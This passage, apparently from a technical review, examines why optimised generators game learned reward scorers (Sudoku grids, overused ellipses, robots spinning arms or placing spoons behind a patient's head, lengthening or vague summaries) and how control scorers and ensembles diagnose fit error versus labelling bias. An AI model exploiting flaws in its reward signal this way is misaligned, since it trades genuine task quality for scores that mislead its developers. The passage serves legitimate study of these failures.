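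The gold-scorer experiment had no labelling bias to correct. The second scorer was trained on the same labels as the target, in a different order, and the team added the attacks to the training data without first checking them with the gold scorer. The only new information was the team's assumption that an answer is bad if the target gives it a high score and the second scorer gives it a very low one. The improvement must therefore have come from reduced fit error, though filling coverage gaps could have reduced that error as well as lowering sensitivity.

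Training on the attacker's answers helped a lot, which is still puzzling because ordinary optimisation seldom produces such answers. The added pairs may also have corrected milder errors. In the gold-scorer experiment, for example, generators trained against the hardened scorer showed little sign of exploiting length. Less targeted pairs also helped. Another method, RRM, adds pairs in which the worse answer answers a different question. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong competitor to their own method, although training with it was less stable.

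Wu and colleagues hardened a scorer without adding any verdict that one answer was better than another. For each labelled answer y they generated a paraphrase y′, and trained the scorer to minimise the average of

(S(y) − label)² + α · (S(y) − S(y′))²

The second term penalises any difference between the two scores, whatever the label, and α was 10. On chat questions, training with this penalty reduced the loss of accuracy from edits from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Only adding the paraphrases to the training data with their original labels reduced the loss to 12.2 points. The penalty also made the scorer more robust to edits that had little in common with paraphrasing, which suggests that the scorer had not just memorised exceptions.

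Best-of-64 selection and a form of training based on it both produced better answers with the hardened scorer than with the standard one, winning up to 59 per cent of comparisons. This supports the view that fit error mattered. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the final answers, so its biases may have influenced both. Wu and colleagues also tested only one value of n, so the hardened scorer may have selected better answers at every level of optimisation without delaying the point at which quality starts to fall.

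Pathmanathan and Huang's results are harder to interpret. They corrected errors found near 5 per cent of their training pairs, which enlarged the data by about 10 per cent. The new scorers were more robust on average to wordiness, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other, or by about three and nine pairs out of 512. Generators optimised against the new scorers did about as well as those optimised against the original ones, or slightly better. But Pathmanathan and Huang did not track quality as optimisation increased, so their results cannot show whether gaming began later.

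## Thin coverage, spurious correlation and noisy labels

The training data for Robometer, the scorer that rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer, probably contained too few mistakes of that kind. Neither biased labels nor a fragile neural network explains this failure well. All of the labels may have been correct, in which case a better labelling guide would not have helped, and a scorer that was not a neural network might have made the same mistake. Labels can also mislead a scorer when they are correct but unrepresentative, or when a few of them are wrong at random.

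### Outputs that nobody labelled

After their experiment with mislabelled grids ending in 7, Pang and colleagues ran another in which every label was correct but every labelled grid, valid or invalid, ended in 1. The scorer learned from 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids and classified 96.5 per cent of test grids correctly. It accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. When the team optimised a generator against this scorer, the average score of its grids rose above 0.8, although fewer than 10 per cent were valid.

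A person who had worked out the rules of Sudoku from these grids would have applied them to grids ending in 2. But because of the gap in the data, a scorer that accepted every grid ending in 2 would have fitted the labels equally well, and the network did not learn to apply the rules to those grids.

Something similar happened in a summarisation task, where the generator had to write a summary faithful to each of several articles. The labels recorded whether an article supported a summary, and the shortest labelled summary had seven tokens. After optimisation, more than 90 per cent of the generator's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues attribute this to missing coverage, but they concede that an article can technically support a nearly empty summary. If the labellers would have approved such summaries, the scorer made no fit error, and more labels of the same kind would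 only have reinforced its high scores. The problem would then be labelling bias, because the labellers were asked only about faithfulness.

The team's third example uses BLEURT, a scorer trained on expert ratings of translations. Only 58 of its 247,157 labelled translations were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40 per cent of their three-token sequences were repeats. Among translations of long passages, BLEURT gave highly repetitive ones an average of 42.7 and those with little repetition 42.3. Training a German-to-English translator on BLEURT raised its average score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became more repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty. The shortage of repetitive examples explains why BLEURT did not penalise repetition, but it does not explain why repetition increased, since BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations only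 0.4 points higher.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also blame limited preference data for gaming in language model training.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong rule

Coverage can also be thin, less obviously, when the labelled outputs that include a feature are nearly all good. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on 200,000 valid Sudoku grids and 200,000 randomly chosen invalid ones, again with correct labels. In 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids, the last row repeated a digit. Random filling would produce about the same share, since nine random digits are all different only 0.09 per cent of the time. A scorer that checked only the last row, and none of the other 26 rows, columns and boxes, would therefore have misjudged only about 200 of the 400,000 grids.

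The trained scorer classified 99.9 per cent of test grids correctly. Early in optimisation, the generator produced 133,283 grids with no repeated digit in the last row. Of these, 92.8 per cent were invalid, and the invalid ones scored 0.983 on average, almost as high as the valid ones at 0.999. The scorer also had weaknesses beyond the shortcut, because grids that did repeat a digit in the last row still averaged 0.67. The generator had first learned to imitate valid grids, so its mistakes probably differed from the random ones in the labelled data.

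The same team found a natural example in machine translation. Experts had marked up to five errors in each Chinese-to-English translation, and a scorer learned to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had left 98.3 per cent of ellipses unmarked. The generator received a score for every token, and an ellipsis always scored close to the maximum of 1. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three-quarters. The generator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

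In another run the generator overused "conduct", producing phrases such as "conduct the campaign day". The word made up only 0.01 per cent of the labelled tokens but was error-free about 95 per cent of the time. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would lead the generator to overuse others, which might be less noticeable.

The experts labelled each ellipsis correctly for the sentence it appeared in. But translators and translation systems had mostly put ellipses where they belonged, so the labels showed only that an ellipsis was usually harmless when there was a reason for it, not what would happen if a generator inserted ellipses because they scored well. Optimisation breaks the link between the feature and the reason for it, and a test set drawn from the original translations cannot reveal this because the link still holds there.

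In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in simulated robots. A program supplied both the true reward and the labels for 52,326 comparisons between attempts at each task. The team trained some robots on scorers learned from these labels and others directly on the true reward.

| Task | Scorer's accuracy on test comparisons | Success when trained on the scorer | Success when trained on the true reward |
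|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each scorer rated the robots trained on it above the more successful ones, so weak optimisation cannot explain the failures. In the feeding task, most labelled attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The scorer learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller distance. This difference is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it, so the scorer rated a spoon behind the patient's head above one in the mouth. In the labelled attempts at the reaching task, fast movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

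When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds from the scorer, performance improved in the reaching and scratching tasks. It did not improve in the feeding task, where the scorer needed the misleading input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

They also hid information about the food from the feeding scorer. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the scorer received all the relevant information. Correcting the labels or using a larger network could not have supplied the missing information.

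In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use "reward confusion" to mean a scorer's dependence on a feature that merely accompanies the rewarded one. In three of their six simple games, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If every labelled agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and a scorer may learn to reward stopping anywhere.

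Whether the scorer learned the right goal depended partly on chance. In one game where the agent also had to avoid lava, standard training gave an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues then had the training program choose which attempts to label, based on how much each would reduce the scorer's uncertainty, and arrange them in a single ranking. With the same labelling budget, the average rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Five runs is a small sample, and they describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Still, the improvement did not require correcting existing labels.

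A scorer can learn the wrong rule without causing gaming. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a scorer on exact rewards from a game in which an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square. The agent hid the goal by standing on it, and the scorer learned to give about 1 whenever no goal was visible. Agents trained on this scorer did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because they had no other way to make the goal disappear. Michaud and colleagues point out that the scorer would fail badly if the game contained an object that removed the goals.

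### Random mistakes that make a network fragile

So far the labels have been correct. Random labeling mistakes can produce the adversarial sensitivity that people usually blame on the network. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for classifiers that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

Suppose that inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing only one class, and that 1 per cent of the training labels are flipped at random. With 76,000 training examples, each cluster contains 7.6 wrong labels on average. The chance that a given cluster contains none is about e^(−7.6), or 0.05 per cent, so the chance that at least one of the 100 clusters contains none is at most about 5 per cent. If every cluster contains a wrong label, an attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can always make the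 classifier err. The classifier may still be accurate on new inputs if its errors are confined to tiny regions around the wrongly labelled examples.

The proof applies to any classifier that fits the labels exactly, whether or not it is a neural network. In an experiment with neural networks, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random variation to one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some labels and trained a network until it fitted every label. In one setting, ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise levels, while error under attack rose sharply. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images.

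Randomly flipped labels don't change the label target, so the error they cause is fit error, even though it comes from wrong labels and a training method that reproduces them. A developer could reduce it by averaging several labels per output, or by stopping training before the network fits the mistakes.

It is unclear how far the result applies to scorers. A scorer trained only briefly may never fit its wrong labels, and the theorem allows changes as large as a whole cluster, which may not be small. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that linear classifiers trained on adversarial examples can fit noisy labels and still be almost optimally robust to moderate changes. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem, but its experiments suggest that natural label noise does less damage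 than uniformly random noise. Sanyal and colleagues also say that networks in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised mistakes alone would make them.

The robot experiments offer more direct evidence about scorers. Tien and colleagues simulated a labeller who sometimes preferred the worse attempt, more often when the two were close in quality. In the largest dataset, this made only 2.9 per cent of the labels wrong. The scorers' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots trained with them did much worse. The damage was especially large when the scorer also received irrelevant inputs, so noise and spurious correlation reinforced each other.

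The team also measured how far the scorers for the feeding task were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On the labelled attempts, the scorer trained with noise was slightly closer (0.136) than the one trained without it (0.165). On the behaviour that optimisation produced, the scorer trained with noise was further away (0.164, against 0.130). These figures average only three runs, but they suggest that noise can do harm that an ordinary test would miss.

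### Discarding suspect preferences

If noise makes scorers easier to game, removing wrong labels should help. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the scores of texts that have similar meanings and leaves out a chosen share of the most inconsistent examples. The researchers flipped labels in the training data but not in the test data. On a dataset of safety judgements, discarding suspect labels reduced error more than enlarging the network did. Ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.087 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 0.078 with one about ten times larger, while SelectiveRM gave 0.066 with the smaller model.

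The benefits after optimisation were less consistent. Generators based on the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.018 to 0.051 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on three safety tests when trained with the SelectiveRM scorer. The paper attributes the lower scores from ordinary training to reward hacking. But it does not report how quality changed as optimisation increased, so the gains may not reflect less gaming.

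The paper's highest estimate of noise in existing data also needs caution. An automatic tool flagged 48 per cent of the labels in SHP, a public collection of human preferences. If all of those labels were wrong, the dataset would carry almost no information, because choosing at random between two options would be wrong about half the time. The tool probably flags many honest disagreements as well as errors.

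SelectiveRM assumes that a correct label will match the labels of similar texts. If most labellers prefer flattery, their labels will match, and the labels from the few who prefer a frank answer will look like noise. The method could then preserve the bias and discard the evidence against it. The paper acknowledges a related limit, that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern.

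Training that avoids fitting noisy labels can also reduce coverage of rare cases. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits and trained a network on adversarial examples. The network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which had been randomised. In ordinary datasets, however, networks trained this way also failed to fit correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a rare kind of cat, and then misclassified similar test images. A training method that avoids fitting isolated labels cannot easily distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on the only example of something rare.

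### Fragility that comes from useful features

Correct labels can make a network fragile too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the labels but that people cannot see. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives small changes an attacker makes to the input.

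Suppose a good translation agency's software inserts an invisible character, which therefore appears in 60 per cent of good translations and 40 per cent of bad ones. Let f be 1 if the character is present and −1 if it is absent, and let y be 1 for good translations and −1 for bad ones. If good and bad translations are equally common, the average of y × f is 0.2, so the character is a useful feature for a scorer. But it is not robust, because anyone can add or delete it without changing the translation. An attacker who deleted it from every good translation and added it to every bad one would bring the average to −1.

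To show that image classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a cat to people might be labelled "dog". A new classifier trained only on these images achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that help to recognise real dogs.

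In a second experiment, the team rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust classifier, so the fragility depended on the data as well as the training method. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the non-robust features also reduced accuracy on natural images.

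On this account, a fragile scorer may have done what its training rewarded. It used every feature that helped predict the labels, including the character, which kept predicting them until an optimiser began to manipulate it. Correcting wrong labels would not help, and more labelled data from the same source would make the scorer rely on the character more. Labelled examples of bad translations with the character added would reduce that reliance.

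The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have constructed some that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of network weights. They fit the usual idea of a fragile network much better. None of these studies measured how much of the gaming of scorers comes from each kind.

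### Whether fit error means a faulty network

A defender of the network explanation could reply that nearly all of these cases come from fit error. The labellers would have rejected a misplaced ellipsis or a spoon behind the patient's head, so an optimiser that received their verdicts directly would not have exploited either. The nearly empty summaries may be an exception, but a perfect fit would stop the gaming in the other cases.

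The reply is right about fit error, and the network does contribute to it. Several rules fitted the labels in these experiments, and training settled on a bad one. Some but not all runs in the water-glass games learned the right goal, so a different network could have done better with similar data.

But it does not follow that the network is fragile or that a better one is the best remedy. The likely effects of three repairs differ from case to case:

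| Case | Correct the existing labels | Change the network or its training | Label other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids that all end in 1 | Nothing to correct | May help, but the labels cannot show which network guesses well | Helps |
| Overused ellipses | Nothing to correct | Uncertain | Helps, though other words may take their place |
| Spoon behind the head | Nothing to correct | A larger scorer helps if labels are plentiful | Helps |
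| Scorer that cannot detect food | Nothing to correct | Helps only if the scorer receives the missing information | Does not help |
| Memorised mistakes | Helps | Helps if training stops in time | May not help if the new labels are equally noisy |

People who blame fragile networks usually recommend the middle column, which had mixed results in these experiments. When Tien and colleagues enlarged their scorers, performance improved steadily only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task, it rose and then fell below its starting level. In one comparison, the larger scorer was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the labelled attempts (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that optimisation produced (0.707 against 0.598). A developer who compared the two scorers by their fit to the labelled attempts would have chosen the larger one,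 even though it was less accurate on the optimised behaviour.

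## Tests that rescore gamed outputs with a second scorer

A developer can look for fit error without new labels by rescoring the optimised outputs with a control scorer that the optimiser never used. If the two scorers disagree, that suggests fit error, because both should reproduce the same label target. Agreement is weaker evidence against fit error, because two scorers can make the same mistake.

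### Choosing what to change

How a control scorer differs from the original determines what researchers can learn from it. They usually change the random seed (which fixes the random choices in training), the sample of labelled outputs or, for scorers built on language models, the pretraining (earlier training on large amounts of general text).

| What differs in the control scorer | Errors that can cause disagreement | Errors that both scorers may share |
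|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of training | Labelling bias, and any mistake learned from the labelled sample or the pretraining |
| Sample of labelled outputs | Accidents of the sample, such as memorised wrong labels | Labelling bias, mistakes from pretraining, and gaps or spurious correlations found in both samples |
| Pretraining | Accidents of pretraining | Labelling bias, and gaps or spurious correlations in the labelled data |

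The labels for both scorers must come from the same process. If novices labelled one sample and experts the other, the scorers would have different targets and would disagree even if each fitted its own perfectly.

The normal model of selection illustrates how much a control scorer can miss. In that model, the winner's average score of 3.90 included 0.97 points of fit error and 0.24 of labelling bias. Suppose that half the variance of the fit error comes from the seed and half from gaps in the labelled data. A control scorer with a new seed but the same data would rate the winner at 3.42 on average. The drop of 0.48 is the error due to the seed. The control scorer still overrates the winner by 0.73, and we can't tell from its rating how much of that is bias.

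### Molecules that only one scorer rates highly

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) applied this test to drug design in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. Langevin and colleagues later reproduced the experiment and described its design. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of measured biological activity, and recorded whether molecules were active against one of three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2).

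For each protein, Renz and colleagues randomly split the molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active ones, then trained three random forests. One forest, trained on the first half, guided the optimisation. The other two were controls, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the second half.

Renz and colleagues ran three optimisers: a genetic algorithm, a neural network that wrote molecules as text and was repeatedly retrained on its own best results, and a search that moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of possible molecules. The optimised score rose, but both control scores lagged and sometimes fell. The molecules also came to resemble those in the first half of the data more than those in the second. They concluded that the optimisers were exploiting quirks of one model and one sample, and recommended stopping optimisation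 when the control scores stopped rising.

Langevin and colleagues point out that this advice has a drawback when data are scarce, because molecules reserved for a control scorer cannot help train the scorer that guides the search. These datasets were already small. The EGFR set contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each forest had about 20 active molecules to learn from.

### Disagreement that existed before optimisation

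Renz and colleagues assumed that the three forests would have agreed about high-scoring molecules without an optimiser. Langevin and colleagues tested this by setting aside a tenth of each dataset, training the three forests on the rest and comparing the forests' scores on the held-out molecules. Few of these molecules scored highly, so the team enlarged the set tenfold with close chemical relatives, made by varying the groups attached to certain rings.

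The forests trained on different halves gave different scores to these untouched molecules, and the difference grew with the score. For all three proteins, the average difference was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 among the molecules that the first forest rated highest. For EGFR, molecules that the first forest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 received less than 0.2 from the forest trained on the other half. An optimiser that simply picked the highest-scoring ordinary molecules would have produced a similar gap.

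To see whether this explained the lag during optimisation, the team divided the range of scores into 25 bands and recorded the distribution of control scores among the untouched molecules in each band. For every molecule the optimiser generated, they drew ten control scores at random from the matching band to estimate what the control scores would be if optimisation had added no disagreement. The actual control scores never fell below the range that contained 95 per cent of the draws. For EGFR and DRD2, the highest-scoring untouched molecules already resembled the first half of the data, so optimisation did not introduce that resemblance either.

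The test was lenient because it compared averages over many molecules with a range that describes individual molecules. Averages vary much less, so one could fall well short of expectations and still lie inside the range. The control forest with a new seed is also harder to explain, because on untouched molecules its disagreement with the first forest did not grow with the score. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisers may still have exploited quirks of the scorer, but their result shows that a lagging control score is not enough to prove it.

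A control score can lag behind the original score even when the original scorer is right about the outputs on average, so the lag does not prove that the original scorer overrates them. Suppose that quality varies normally across molecules with a standard deviation of 1, and that each scorer gets a noisy reading of a molecule's quality, with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of quality is then half the reading, because half the variation in the readings is error. When the original scorer's reading is 3, its score is 1.5, and the molecules that receive this score do have an average quality of 1.5. The control scorer's readings for the same molecules also average 1.5, so its scores average 0.75.

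Both scorers in this example make fit errors on individual molecules, so disagreement still indicates fit error. But the control scorer may be the one in error, scoring a molecule too low. A forest trained on 20 active molecules could easily miss an active molecule of another type. Langevin and colleagues had no measured activities for most of their enlarged test set, so their comparison shows how far the forests disagreed but not which was closer to the true activity.

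### What happened with better-matched scorers

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the forests' predictions agreed for molecules that had not been optimized. For the protein ALDH1, they chose 128 molecules that formed 64 pairs with similar structures, 18 pairs active and 46 inactive, and put one member of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the earlier data but changed the forests. They used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of every branch instead of one, so a single odd molecule could no longer determine a branch's prediction.

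When the same three optimisers were run again, the control scores stayed close to the optimised score. If the optimisers had been exploiting quirks of a particular forest, some gap should have reappeared. This suggests that most of the original gap arose because the forests were trained on too little information to give matching scores, and that better data or more cautious training could remove it.

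But Langevin and colleagues had also changed the starting molecules for the search. Renz and colleagues had used a random selection from ChEMBL, many of them presumably unlike the forests' training data. Langevin and colleagues considered such a mismatch a flaw in the design, so they started from the molecules they had set aside. They report no run that changed only the forests or only the starting molecules. The gap may have closed because of the better-matched forests, the more familiar starting molecules, or both.

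In the ALDH1 task, giving each half a near-copy of every molecule makes the two forests agree, but it also leaves the same gaps in their training data. If neither half contains a certain kind of inactive molecule, both forests may classify such molecules as active. The JAK2 result is more informative here because the team changed how the forests learned without making their data more alike.

Agreement between forests did not guarantee good molecules. Even in the two new tasks, the neural network that wrote molecules as text produced chains of repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long strands with sulphur-sulphur bonds, which no medicinal chemist would want in a drug. Langevin and colleagues conclude that disagreement between scorers and poor chemistry are largely separate problems. The labels recorded activity against one protein, not whether a molecule was stable or possible to make. If true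 quality means usefulness as a drug candidate, this is labelling bias, and even a scorer that fitted the labels perfectly would miss these flaws. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review that still treats the exploitation of scorers as a current risk, recommends building basic chemical constraints into the reward, such as filters for undesirable structures, which would supply some of the information missing from the activity labels.

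All the scorers in these experiments were random forests. Langevin and colleagues found similar disagreement when they represented the molecules in other ways, for example by physical and chemical properties. Because a score can diverge from the control scores without a neural network in the scorer, small, noisy datasets are a better explanation here than anything specific to neural networks.

### Two halves of a preference dataset

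Text scorers are trained on far more labels than these forests were, but a gap still appears between the optimised scorer and its controls. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human preference data in half and trained separate scorers on each half. They then optimised language models against scorers from one half and rated the results with scorers from the other.

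The models and scorers came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, every model trained against a scorer with 52 billion parameters, and in another, each trained against a scorer of its own size. In all cases, the optimised scorer and the control scorers gave similar ratings early in training, but the control scorers later gave lower ones. Larger scorers were more robust than smaller ones.

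Bai and colleagues interpret the divergence as a sign that the models had exploited the scorer they trained against. In the molecule experiments, however, disagreement between forests grew with the score even on untouched molecules, and the gap between preference scorers might also grow on ordinary answers. Comparing the scorers from the two halves on ordinary answers that score as high as the optimised ones would show how much of the gap optimisation had added. This check becomes impossible once optimised answers score higher than any ordinary one, which is also where a scorer is most likely to be wrong.

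Either way, the gap indicates fit error, because both halves came from the same pool of labels. The experiment cannot show how much gaming went undetected, because labelling bias would have affected both halves equally and, as Bai and colleagues warn, their two sets of scorers may have failed in correlated ways.

### Twenty-five scorers trained on the same preferences

Scorers built on the same pretrained language model may also share that model's mistakes. To measure this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and determined which part of a large text collection they read. They then trained each version as a scorer five times, with different seeds but the same labels, which gave 25 scorers. They repeated this at three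 model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the article.

The 25 scorers performed almost equally well on ordinary tests. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these scorers with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40 per cent of the time. Two with the same pretraining agreed 57 per cent of the time, and chance would give about 6 per cent.

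When scorers choose different summaries, the difference may not matter, since the best two of 16 may be almost equally good. The scorers' ratings better show how much the choice matters. The table shows how the largest scorers rated the Reddit summaries that one of them had selected.

| n | Rating by the scorer that selected | Average rating by scorers with the same pretraining | Average rating by scorers with different pretraining |
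|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Selecting from 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points on other scorers with the same pretraining and 1.68 on scorers with different pretraining. Rescoring with the same pretraining therefore detects only about half of the disagreement found with different pretraining. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that Bai and colleagues, whose scorers shared their pretraining data, understated the effect of gaming. The problem persisted with larger scorers. The gain on scorers with different pretraining was about 80 per cent of the original gain at 220 million parameters and 76 per cent at 3 billion.

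All the ratings in the table were still rising at n = 64, so there is no sign that quality had begun to fall, but best-of-64 is fairly weak optimisation. Reinforcement learning applied much more optimisation, and as it progressed, the scorers increasingly disagreed about how to rank the generator's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the scorers had different pretraining.

### Averaging scorers to find the cause

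An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers, for example by averaging them. Developers use ensembles to reduce gaming, but ensembles can also help diagnose it. Averaging cancels errors that differ between scorers but doesn't change the labels. If a generator optimised against the average does better than one optimised against a single scorer, errors specific to single scorers must have caused some of the gaming.

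Eisenstein and colleagues compared single scorers with averages of five. They rated the results with a larger scorer, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the same preferences. The table gives its average rating of Reddit summaries after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.03 and with a weaker penalty of 0.01, which allows more optimisation.

| Scorer that guided training | 770 million parameters: penalty 0.03 | 770 million parameters: penalty 0.01 | 220 million parameters: penalty 0.03 | 220 million parameters: penalty 0.01 |
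|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scorer | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With scorers of 770 million parameters, the extra optimisation made the summaries slightly worse when it used a single scorer, but better when it used five scorers with different pretraining. The labels were the same in both cases, so biased labels alone cannot explain the decline. With the smallest scorers, averaging the scores reduced the decline but did not prevent it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had reported more encouraging results, using labels from a gold scorer.

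The large control scorer used to judge these results was trained on the same labels, so it may have missed some gaming. The team therefore also used PaLM-2, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data. This check found more gaming, since the share of answers that PaLM-2 rated as better fell as the generators moved further from their starting point. The control scorer had apparently approved some answers because of flaws it shared with the scorers being gamed. This check could not show whether those flaws came from biased labels or from shared fit error, because PaLM-2's verdicts were not the label target either.

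### Mistakes that every scorer makes

An ensemble cannot cancel an error that all its members share. In the normal model, if half the variance of the fit error is specific to each scorer, averaging five scorers raises the winner's true quality from 2.69 to 2.84. Averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 2.88, while a perfect fit would raise it to 3.10.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared an ensemble of differently pretrained scorers with each of its members. They found several shared errors by looking for ways optimised outputs had moved far from the labelled ones.

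| Task | In the labelled data | After reinforcement learning with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists | About half contained lists |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers preferred slightly longer summaries, with slightly more copied text | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence shared with the post |
| Faithful news summaries | Labels recorded only whether one text supported another | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

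In each ensemble, most or all members led to the same change when used alone to guide training. The likely causes differ between ensembles, so agreement among members does not prove that the labels were biased.

The labels give little evidence that labeller bias caused the lists. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so labellers showed no overall preference for them. Labellers might still have liked lists but rejected some answers containing them because those answers were worse in other ways. Otherwise, the scorers made the same fitting error despite different pretraining.

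Gaming through length is harder to attribute to biased labels or fragile networks alone. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and optimisation could have amplified that preference. But the optimised summaries were much longer than the ones labellers had compared, so the scorers were also extrapolating.

The vagueness in the faithfulness task probably comes from labelling bias, and the nearly empty summaries in Pang and colleagues' experiment may have too. A summary that gives no figures has fewer claims to get wrong, so labellers who judge only faithfulness would probably approve of it.

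Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure of ensembles to how they behave far from the labelled data. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases, so their disagreement is a useful warning there, but they can all extrapolate in the same way to unfamiliar outputs. For example, straight-line scorers fitted to similar labelled answers would all overrate the worthless 1,000-word answer by nearly the same amount, so their agreement would be misleading. Scorers can also share adversarial weaknesses, because an edit that exploits a useful but invisible feature may fool every network that learned that feature.

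### Tracing a shared mistake to its source

Changing one thing about the second scorer at a time can narrow down where a shared error came from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. It compared scorers built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Llama scorers leaned towards words about agency, such as personal achievement, and Gemma scorers towards words about communion, or connection with others. More preference data narrowed the difference, but in a set of scorers whose design preserved more of the original language model, a striking difference remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Two Llama scorers could therefore agree on an answer because of a leaning that came from neither the labellers nor the preference data. Using a Gemma scorer as the second scorer would give a better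 chance of detecting that leaning.

Other errors appear to come from the training that turns a language model into a scorer. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often scorers favoured one added opening phrase over another when the response stayed the same. The language models had different leanings before they were trained on preferences and similar ones afterwards, and the paper attributes the bias mainly to this training. If scorers built from different language models acquire the same error from the same data, the data are the likely cause. But the labels may still be correct, because all the scorers could have learned the same spurious correlation.

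Bai and colleagues describe an error whose cause would remain unclear even after such comparisons. They gave their scorers two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was long and confident but contained mistakes, including a claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The scorers strongly preferred the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this answer misled the scorers because researchers had written it, while the scorers had been trained only on text written by models. If so, the error came from a coverage gap. But crowd-workers in a hurry might also have preferred a detailed answer to an admission of ignorance, in which case the scorers predicted their labellers correctly. Under either explanation, more control scorers trained on the same preferences would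 probably choose the wrong answer too. Having the crowd-workers choose between the two answers would show which explanation is right.

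## Tests that return gamed outputs to the labellers

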